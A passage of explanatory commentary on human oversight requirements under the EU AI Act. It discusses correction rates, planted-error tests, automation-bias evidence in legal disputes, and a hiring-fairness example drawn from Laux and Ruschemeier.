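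In the meantime, organisations have only guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has issued practical recommendations on human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor has published a checklist for human intervention in automated decisions. The checklist is meant for EU bodies, but DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends it to companies too.

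### Would a good result show compliance?

No correction rate, withholding scheme or planted-error test would prove compliance by itself, because the Act doesn't define how effective oversight has to be. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had done as the best available option. They contrast checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that reviewers have had training and that a stop button exists, but reviewers who copied every verdict could still pass. An experiment would catch them because it measures whether reviewers detect bad outputs and override them correctly, but it takes time and expertise, and the organisation may have to repeat it whenever the AI or the staff change.

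Test results could still be valuable evidence in a legal dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the legal standard is effectiveness, so telling reviewers about automation bias is not enough if it makes no difference. They also point out that proving bias usually takes many decisions, and recreating the conditions after a dispute has begun would be slow and expensive. They therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time a reviewer spent on each case. An overseer who had routinely withheld the AI's verdicts from reviewers or planted errors could give those witnesses much better evidence than time stamps.

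That evidence is weaker where nobody can say which answer was right. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose supplier considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the supplier's test. The employer's reviewer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on that threshold. An overseer can't calculate a correction rate until someone decides whether the AI made an error.

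Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that suppliers will design systems that encourage people to overrule the AI too often, because the Act names only the opposite mistake, relying on the AI too much. Such a system could have a high correction rate while its reviewers also rejected many correct verdicts, which would harm the employer and the people concerned. A regulator who asked for correction rates would therefore also need to ask how many correct verdicts the reviewers had overturned.
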